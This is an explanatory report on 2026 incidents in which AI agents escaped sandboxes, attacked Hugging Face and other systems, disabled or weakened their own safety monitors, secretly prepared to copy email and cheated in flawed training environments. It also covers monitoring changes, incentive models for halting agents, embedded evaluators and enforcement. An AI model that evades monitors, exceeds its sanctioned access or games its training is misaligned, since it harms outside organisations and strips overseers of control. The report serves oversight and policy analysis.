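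Human reviewers at Anthropic who dismissed accurate warnings about flawed training environments may also have contributed to the incidents, though less directly. To test the effect of such environments, the company trained a model on 80 that agents had cheated in or could have. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic suspects that flaws it failed to remove contributed to the real incidents. If so, a dismissed warning can lead to harm months later, in a test unrelated to the original environment.

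### The UK institute's test

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported an incident of its own with Claude Mythos 5. It was testing the model without its cyber safeguards and had deliberately given it internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, the model took a total of 19 actions that the institute had not sanctioned.

This weakens the argument that independence alone would have prevented the year's incidents. The institute has no product to release and no reason to ignore bad results, but it still gave the model more access than was safe. Everyone finds it hard to judge where to set boundaries, partly because testers base their expectations on models that are often less capable than the one being tested.

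A short trial might have exposed the problem. If each run had the same 8% chance of an unsanctioned action, ten closely watched runs would have had about a 57% chance of producing at least one. The institute would then have had reason to disconnect the model before running the rest. Such a trial would be much less likely to expose a fault that appears once in thousands of runs.

### What the developers changed

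OpenAI first had to stop the agents, which was difficult. Early on 20 July, its staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents were using for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 23 July, teams reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack. On 29 July, the company found and shut down another version from the same family. A supervisor with the authority to stop an agent also needs a reliable list of where it is running.

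OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning in August on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. The Associated Press reported that the company paused training of its latest models again in September. Among other effects, the pauses delayed research and moved staff to security and safety work.

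OpenAI also now requires that when a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or evaluated with tools, monitors read its reasoning. For OpenAI's most capable models, those in the class of GPT-6 Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools. OpenAI restored internal deployment with monitors that check sequences of actions, because a sequence can reveal a plan whose individual steps look harmless.

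OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts may matter more. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, on-call staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the run continued because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, if the monitor rates the alert as severe, a run that suspicious should stop unless somebody can explain why it is safe.

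The new monitoring has had problems too. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reports that in October, two of OpenAI's agents switched off or weakened monitoring tools during internal coding work, and that agents had launched software without monitoring in several other cases. Like a network limit, a requirement to monitor every agent needs to be enforced by something the agent can't change.

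Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, more briefly, its internal cyber evaluations. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. During the pauses, it moved its most dangerous internal tests to stronger sandboxes and introduced the classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen. It built a similar classifier for training, designed to avoid teaching models to evade it. It also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

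These measures focused on dangerous tests, but the Philadelphia tip came from an ordinary one. In October, Anthropic therefore cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, having previously done so only for cyber tests and some other high-risk ones. It dropped some public tests and moved others offline. Developers usually run public web search tests on the live internet, so the change probably makes Anthropic's models harder to compare with competitors'.

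Anthropic also tested its new safeguards against the cases it had reported, and they blocked every one. Like OpenAI's estimate, this is encouraging but limited evidence, because the company already knew what those cases looked like. The internet cut-off does not depend on recognising bad behaviour, so it should also work against unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour if it is configured correctly.

### What has emerged since the summer

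Developers have kept finding incidents. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of possible cases. By the start of October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), which quotes Reuters.

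On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled the public about safety and failed to take proper precautions. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state, the company has admitted to more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during tests. This is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the state.

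*California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes the 80 cases as escapes from containment, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported them itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI may have used a broader definition for the state than for its public log, which would explain some of the gap between 80 and 19.

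At least once, OpenAI knew about an incident and chose not to publish it. According to outside researchers, its agents had been using a German-language coding wiki since mid-May and had made more than 15,000 edits there. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI defended this choice by saying the case was similar to others it had already shared. That might be a fair reason not to write another technical report, but the people who run the wiki would still have wanted to know who was editing it. OpenAI also said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

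A more recent case suggests that detection may be getting faster, though one quick disclosure of a harmless event is weak evidence. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing e-mail to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts or sent anything, and this had happened only a few weeks earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

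### How far the record counts against developers

The developers found most of the incidents in the table themselves. They had the transcripts, could search them on a scale that few others could afford, and published findings that damaged their reputations. Anthropic could also retrain a model to investigate why the misbehaviour occurred, which a hospital or a regulator could not easily have done. Removing developers from supervision would mean losing these advantages.

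But much of the searching began only after someone else raised the alarm. Anthropic went back through its records because OpenAI had published its case, and OpenAI connected that case to Hugging Face with the help of Hugging Face's own investigation. Otherwise, some of Anthropic's incidents might have gone undiscovered for much longer. A victim with a weaker security team than Hugging Face's might not have noticed anything.

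The number of incidents a company reports is also a poor measure of how well it supervises. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled in 2026, included 21 incidents from Anthropic's own documents and only three from an OpenAI blog post, but Anthropic may simply have published more. The list's compilers say they cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch.

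An independent search could give a rough idea of how many incidents are missing from a developer's list. If the developer finds *a* incidents, outsiders independently find *b*, and *c* appear on both lists, the total is about *ab*/*c*. With 80 incidents on the developer's list and 10 on the outsiders' list, the estimate is 100 if eight incidents appear on both and 400 if only two do. The real total would probably be higher than the estimate, because both searches tend to find the most conspicuous cases. Outsiders need the developer's full list to make this calculation.

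Most of the known harm was small, but the developers deserve only part of the credit. A spam filter stopped the false tip, the wallet held test currency, and Hugging Face itself stopped the attack. Hugging Face still suffered real damage, since agents ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. If the agents had broken into a hospital with fewer security staff, the same week-long delay could have done much more harm.

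Many of the runs also had their safeguards removed for testing, so products on the market are less risky than these runs suggest. The runs are better evidence of how developers supervise agents internally, where safeguards are often off and no customer is watching. Some cases arose outside such tests. The agents that weakened their own monitors in October were doing ordinary coding work, and an Anthropic researcher's agent used a state agency's access token to query a database without paying the usual fee.

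There is stronger evidence that developers failed to use their supervisory powers than that they lacked them. OpenAI had monitors it could have run and staff who had seen the warning signs. Anthropic could have checked its partner's environment before July and reviewed more than a sample of the transcripts. Both companies made large improvements within weeks of the incidents becoming public, which suggests that priorities had been at least as much of an obstacle as technical difficulty.

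## Conflicts of interest and outside evaluators

A company can get its priorities wrong even when everyone in it acts in good faith. Whoever decides whether to halt an agent usually bears all the losses from halting it, while outsiders bear part of the harm if it keeps running.

### Why a supervisor may wait too long

A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows how this can distort a decision. Suppose that halting an agent causes a loss *C*, that letting it run causes harm *H* with probability *q*, and that the supervisor bears a share *s* of the harm. Counting everyone's losses, halting is worthwhile when the expected harm *qH* exceeds *C*, or *q* > *C*/*H*. The supervisor counts all of *C* but only its own share of the harm, so it finds halting worthwhile only when *q* > *C*/(*sH*).

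Suppose halting the agent costs the supervisor $10 million (*C*), the possible harm is $500 million (*H*), and the supervisor bears 20% of that harm (*s* = 0.2). Halting is then worthwhile for everyone together when the risk is above 2%, but for the supervisor only when it is above 10%. At a risk of 5%, the expected harm is $25 million, which is more than the cost of halting. The supervisor's share is only $5 million, which is less than that cost, so the supervisor expects to save money by letting the agent run.

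Liability raises *s* by making the supervisor compensate the people it harms, and a damaged reputation raises it by driving customers away. Neither works if nobody finds out who caused the harm. We can therefore split *s* into the chance *d* that somebody traces the harm to the supervisor and the share *r* of the harm that the supervisor then bears, so that *s* = *dr*. A duty to disclose incidents raises *d*.

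| Chance of tracing the harm (*d*) | Share paid if traced (*r*) | *s* | Supervisor halts when the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 0.2 | 10% |
| 80% | 50% | 0.4 | 5% |
| 40% | 100% | 0.4 | 5% |
| 80% | 100% | 0.8 | 2.5% |

Liability is limited because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company worth $50 billion caused $500 billion of harm, *s* could not exceed 0.1 however strict the law was. The model also leaves out two things that make the conflict worse. A delay that sends customers to a competitor hurts the company much more than it hurts society, so the company's *C* is too high. The supervisor also has to estimate *q*, which nobody knows, and people who would prefer a low estimate tend to find reasons for one.

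OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work after their incidents became public in 2026, as the model predicts when *d* rises. This is weak evidence for the model, though, because both companies also learned from the incidents that *q* was higher than they had thought.

A deployer has the same conflict of interest. Suppose that suspending the hospital's invoice agent for a week would cost $20,000 in overtime, and that a leak of suppliers' bank details would cost $1 million, of which the hospital would bear a quarter. Counting everyone's losses, suspending the agent is worthwhile if the chance of a leak that week is above 2%, but the hospital itself benefits only if the chance is above 8%. Moving supervision from the developer to the hospital would therefore change who has the conflict without removing it.

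An outside evaluator with the power to halt an agent could err in the other direction and halt it too often. If a supervisor bears a share *c* of the cost of halting, *C*, and a share *s* of the harm, *H*, its threshold for halting becomes *cC*/(*sH*), which is right for everyone only when *c* equals *s*. An evaluator that would take some blame for a disaster but bears none of the cost of a delay has a threshold near zero. But if the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, causing a delay may cost the evaluator its next contract, even if nobody at the developer mentions the contract.

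### Changing who pays the auditor

The best evidence on this point comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants needed a yearly pollution audit from a private firm that the plant chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years, randomly assigning about half of 473 plants to it (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

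For those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers later visited a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant's reading met the standard. The plants responded by cutting emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the reduction came mostly from the worst polluters.

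Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. For AI, this suggests that a good reputation is not enough to keep an evaluator honest if its client can replace it.

The comparison is imperfect. An engineer can measure chimney smoke against a legal limit, but evaluators have no agreed limit for how likely a model is to deceive its developer. Plants presumably cleaned up because a regulator with real powers read the reports. The experiment also changed several things at once, so its results don't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements. Gujarat had many auditors and hundreds of plants, while only a handful of organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models.

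Repeat measurements might be the part of factory auditing that transfers best to AI evaluation. A developer can store an exact copy of a model, whereas a factory can't be returned to the state it was in on the day of the audit. A second evaluator could therefore rerun a random sample of the first evaluator's tests on the same model.

### Delegating to the manufacturer's own staff

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do some certification work on its behalf. The manufacturer pays them, but they are supposed to represent the FAA when they check a design. The FAA does this because manufacturers have far more engineers than it does, and those engineers know the aircraft better.

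Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. In its final report, published in September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing and that Boeing had withheld important information.

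In one of the committee's examples, a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA. The committee also obtained a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of respondents in that role said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

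The crashes had several causes, and delegation has worked without disaster on many other aircraft. But the case shows that people with the right knowledge and an official duty to use it may still stay silent if their careers depend on the company. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do this work and forbade managers from interfering with them.

The FAA had the legal power to refuse certification but lacked information that Boeing held. The evaluators who moved into AI companies in 2026 have nearly the opposite problem, because they can see company information but have little legal power to act on it.

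### The pledges of September 2026 and what followed

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He also pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will evaluate Anthropic's models and try to make them misbehave. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, although it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

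Accenture is also one of Anthropic's main business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture, Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and the largest deployment of Claude Code so far. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that there were also no standards for what an embedded evaluator may see or must report.

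On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, the non-profit whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had started to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, adds that the six-person team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. In September, Anthropic had said that METR would pay for its own participation.

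Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest level, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level, an evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact some details. The highest level, where METR is the only evaluator so far, provides employee-like access and publication rights similar to those at the middle level.

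SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has already published a trial review of the previous one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic is also in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face, which agents from an Anthropic competitor attacked in July.

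OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks are more specific than METR's at Anthropic:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
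- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It also has a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this will take six weeks.
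- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish findings.

### What the evaluators can see and publish

Until recently, developers had much more control over publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract terms that required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing. The company treated everything an unreleased model produced as confidential, so assessors needed permission to publish even their own test results for such a model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Anthropic could edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5 in September,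 though METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Negotiations over the new arrangements were difficult. CNA reports that both companies, fearing leaks of trade secrets, had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic then became more open. The companies' agreements differ considerably.

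| Question | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and data | Similar to the company's own risk assessors, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Different for each assessor and limited to the agreed task |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Restricted, with advance approval of staff for Apollo Research and Transluce |
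| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Apollo Research will publish two reports; Goodfire will publish findings as it goes |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | For Apollo Research, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Stopping a run | No such power announced | No such power announced |

Anthropic's offer is closer to what Amodei and Altman promised. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, says that Anthropic wants its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. METR can also object publicly to a redaction, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed, so readers would at least know about the disagreement.

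Critics have focused on the limits OpenAI places on its assessors. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which staff the team may interview. It can withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not neutral, but the assessors' announcements confirm many of the restrictions.

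Informal conversations may be the greatest loss. If an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved approaches Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who notes that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An employee who wanted to tell an outsider about an ignored warning, such as the one in June, would have to do so with the company's knowledge.

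OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it has a process for providing statements about what they learn informally. Apollo Research can publish information from a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

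In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves some credit for admitting them voluntarily, but has not kept Altman's promise. This seems right. Assessors with access to the training data and monitoring records for a single run can learn a great deal about it. But an employee studying the same question could follow an unexpected lead into another team's work, and most of OpenAI's assessors can't do that without asking.

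### Access without the power to stop

None of the announced arrangements allows an evaluator to halt a training run or disconnect an agent, so the evaluators are not supervisors in the sense relevant here. If METR's team at Anthropic saw agents attacking an outside company, it could alert Anthropic's staff and later publish what happened, but Anthropic would still decide whether to stop them.

In the incentive model, publication works by raising *d*, the chance that outsiders learn what the developer did. This can change a developer's behaviour before anything goes wrong, because its managers know that somebody may later publicise their decision. The effect is weaker when a report takes months, or when the evaluator examines only one run that the developer has agreed to. It also depends on readers caring enough to punish the developer.

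Letting evaluators stop a run would have drawbacks. An evaluator that loses nothing from a delay might halt too readily, and one that the developer pays might be reluctant to halt at all. Evaluators new to the company could also misread an alarming transcript that its engineers would recognise as harmless. A limited power would reduce these risks. For example, an evaluator could pause a run for 24 hours, after which a senior executive could restart it only by giving written reasons that the evaluator was free to publish. The developer would keep the final decision but would have to act to resume the run.

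### How independent the evaluators are

On 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for "meaningfully independent" embedded evaluators. The Straits Times reports that they set three minimum conditions: a frontier AI company should not own or govern the evaluator, the two should have no other significant business together, and the evaluator should accept no reward that depends on its findings.

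Accenture does not appear to meet the condition about other business. It makes money by helping clients adopt Claude, so a damaging report about Claude could hurt its sales. However, Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that it struck a similar partnership with OpenAI just before the one with Anthropic. Selling both companies' products makes it less likely to favour either, but it still gains when businesses buy more AI. eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026) notes that Faculty had worked with both developers on safety before Accenture moved to buy it, so Faculty's team probably has relevant experience.

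Even the letter's condition on payment may be too weak. Auditors in Gujarat had a reason to report false readings even without contracts that rewarded doing so, because they knew plants could hire someone else the following year. An AI evaluator on a fixed fee faces the same pressure if the developer decides whether to renew the contract.

Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence. But Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work because its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, so the public should probably not treat its work as an audit.

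METR's independence is harder to judge. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question it because of METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This answers the concern that Anthropic could cut METR's budget, but it doesn't fully answer Sacks's criticism, because it doesn't rule out money from investors in AI companies, and friendships can influence a judgement without any payment.

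METR's record offers some reassurance. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by two Claude models was low, but published several objections to the company's argument. For instance, it thought a model might pursue bad goals without mentioning them in its written reasoning, which would make some of Anthropic's evidence less convincing. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had changed its report in response.

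Such a record can show that METR is willing to disagree, but not how often it chooses not to object. A reader who shares Sacks's doubts would want a second evaluator, with different funders and no friends at Anthropic, to examine the same material. Few organisations fit that description, since people usually learn to evaluate advanced models by working at the companies that build them or alongside their staff.

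### The argument that only insiders know enough

Developers can argue that an outsider will always be less competent than their own staff. The FAA delegated to Boeing for a similar reason, and the argument is serious. An engineer who built a training system knows which alerts are normal, which records are incomplete and whom to ask. By the time an outsider has learned this, the company may have replaced the system.

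The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so little time and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. According to Mother Jones, one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Some experiments are also impractical for outsiders. In 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous its open-weight model could become if somebody retrained it for harm. It asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat the experiment, because few organisations outside the major labs had the necessary infrastructure and skills. OpenAI changed the experiment in response to the reviewers' advice.

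Outsiders' lack of knowledge matters less when they get proper access. METR lists two exercises from 2026 in which its staff spent three weeks attacking a developer's internal monitoring. One METR employee tested part of Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities. Later, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system and also found new ones. The companies' engineers knew their monitors much better but had missed these weaknesses. Someone who did not build a system may be more willing to assume it is broken.

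The knowledge argument therefore supports embedding evaluators more than excluding them. In July 2026, METR made a more specific case in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which sets out the questions an outside investigation should answer, the access it might require and how investigators should share their findings. Tom's Guide reports that METR's approach includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the misaligned behaviour.

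Investigators need these three kinds of access to answer different questions. In the Hugging Face case, transcripts could show what the agents did and what they wrote about their reasons. Only interviews could establish why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after the alert in June. To find out whether flawed practice tasks had taught the agents to cheat, an investigator would need the training records and possibly the ability to train a model. The investigators in August had much more access to transcripts than to staff or training records.

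In October, METR went further and asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about limits on access. For studies of unreleased models, it wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee working on similar questions.

Wider access creates a security risk that developers are right to take seriously. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. An attacker who wants a developer's secrets could target whichever evaluator has the weakest defences. Having evaluators work on the developer's premises and hardware, as METR does at Anthropic, reduces this risk without hiding anything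 from them.

The number of evaluators is a harder limit. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He says six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. METR's team can read only a tiny fraction of Anthropic's transcripts, so it will have to sample them, search them with AI, or rely on the company to point out what matters. It could miss a serious problem with any of these methods.

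### Four remedies

Reforms can change who funds the evaluator, who chooses it, whom the developer's own supervisor reports to, or what happens to an employee who speaks up.

| Remedy | What it would improve | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled or state funding | A developer could not punish a critical report by cutting fees | The developer could still restrict access |
| Assigned evaluators | A developer could not pick a friendly evaluator | Few evaluators are qualified, and many have ties to developers |
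| Separate internal reporting line | Somebody inside could stop an agent without asking the people whose deadline depends on it | The company still employs that person |
| Whistleblower protection | Outsiders could learn what the company did not record or disclose | It helps only when an employee notices a problem |

A shared fund could charge each developer according to its spending on training and pay evaluators regardless of what they find. Donations already provide an alternative to developers' money. METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, a large sum for a non-profit but small beside the $1 billion or more that Anthropic expects to invest with Accenture. State funding could be larger and more stable, but a government that wants faster AI development might cut the budget of an evaluator that recommended a pause. A mixture of sources is probably safer than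 any single one.

The plants in Gujarat also lost the right to choose their auditor, and funding alone would not have been enough without that change. For AI, a public body or an independent fund could draw each developer's evaluator from a list of qualified ones, excluding any with commercial ties to the developer. Evaluators need months to learn a company's systems, so a term of two or three years seems more practical than a new draw every year. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations, and assignment could help newer evaluators gain experience. At first, though, the list might be so short that the draw would make little difference.

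Separate reporting lines can work much faster than any outside body. The person on call when a monitor raises an alert could report to the board's risk committee instead of the head of research, with pay that does not depend on release dates. If such a person had been in charge at OpenAI on 27 June, the tests might have stopped two weeks before the attack. But separate reporting lines aren't sufficient. In Boeing's survey, many of the employees who represented the FAA felt pressure even though they had a formal duty to somebody other than their managers.

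Whistleblower protection can reveal problems that an evaluator would not think to look for. During its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had raised a whistleblowing complaint about the risk report or the evidence behind it. The question is useful, but if staff are afraid to complain, a company can honestly answer no even when they have concerns. Confidential conversations with embedded evaluators would be safer for employees, who could describe a problem to an expert without going to the press. OpenAI's rule that Apollo Research must involve the company before talking to unapproved staff removes much of this benefit, and OpenAI could change it with little difficulty.

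These remedies work best together because they protect different people. An internal supervisor can halt an agent within minutes, and an evaluator whom the developer neither chose nor pays can later check whether she should have halted it sooner. If her managers overruled her, she needs to be able to tell the evaluator without risking her job.

A hospital can apply the same idea without METR. The clerk who watches the invoice agent could be allowed to suspend it without asking the finance director, whose budget pays for the overtime. The hospital's internal auditor, who reports to the board, could recheck a random sample of the agent's payments every month, including some the clerk had approved.

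## How the restrictions can be enforced

The hospital can enforce its own limits on the invoice agent, because it controls the agent's accounts and can close them. Enforcement is harder when one organisation has to impose limits on another, for example when a government wants a developer to confine agents that run on the developer's own machines.

### Four steps

Enforcement requires a rule precise enough that people can tell when someone breaks it, a way to detect the breach, someone with the power to act, and a consequence that matters to the offender. A duty to "use agents responsibly" is too vague, because a developer and a regulator could disagree about what it means. A ban on contacting outside addresses during a hacking test works better, because people can check the network log to see whether an agent broke it.

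A weakness at any step undermines the rest. Suppose a rule clearly covers 80% of the harmful conduct it targets, and an authority detects half of those breaches and penalizes half of the ones it detects. Only 20% of the harmful conduct then leads to a penalty. The expected cost of a $1.5 billion fine is therefore $300 million, so a company that gains $400 million by breaking the rule still profits on average. If the authority detected 90% of breaches, the expected cost would rise to $540 million and the company would do better to comply.

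The table applies the four steps to several instruments, with California's permits for driverless cars as a comparison. The last column shows whether each one covers a developer's use of its own agents.

| Instrument | Precise rule | Detection | Power to act | Consequence | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Weak; companies will set the standards | Internal team and outside auditor | The company's board | Mostly reputation | Yes, on paper |
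| Anthropic's former pledge to pause | Fairly precise | Anthropic's own tests | Anthropic | Mostly reputation | Yes |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Broad duties, with details in a voluntary code | Company reports; Commission tests | European Commission | Fines; withdrawal of the model | Partly |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Depends on the audit standard | Yearly independent audit | The state | A critical audit and state action | If the audit includes it |
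| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Concerns auditors | State checks on auditors | The state | Falls mainly on auditors | Only through the audits |
| California driverless permits | No driverless cars without a permit | Crash reports and public view | Department of Motor Vehicles | Immediate loss of the right to operate | Covers tests on public roads |

### Promises that a company can take back

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes a one-page document with four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent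 directors oversee both.

The accord covers agents' behaviour more directly than most laws do. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The promise extends to training, so it applies to unreleased agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

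The accord is much weaker on the other steps. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies will meet to set standards, but until they agree, two developers could pass audits of very different difficulty. If an auditor finds a serious fault, only the company's own board has to act. Trump called the accord "morally binding". At a hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law.

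Even a voluntary promise can have legal effects. If a company tells customers that it monitors all its agents but does not, a consumer protection authority can treat the statement as deception. California's suit against OpenAI includes such an allegation, and Tom's Guide reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is investigating the whole industry. But deception is easiest to prove when the promise was specific, so companies have a reason to keep their promises vague. Companies that cooperate on safety also risk antitrust suits. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed some over AI companies' alleged coordination to slow development.

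Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to pausing the development of more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

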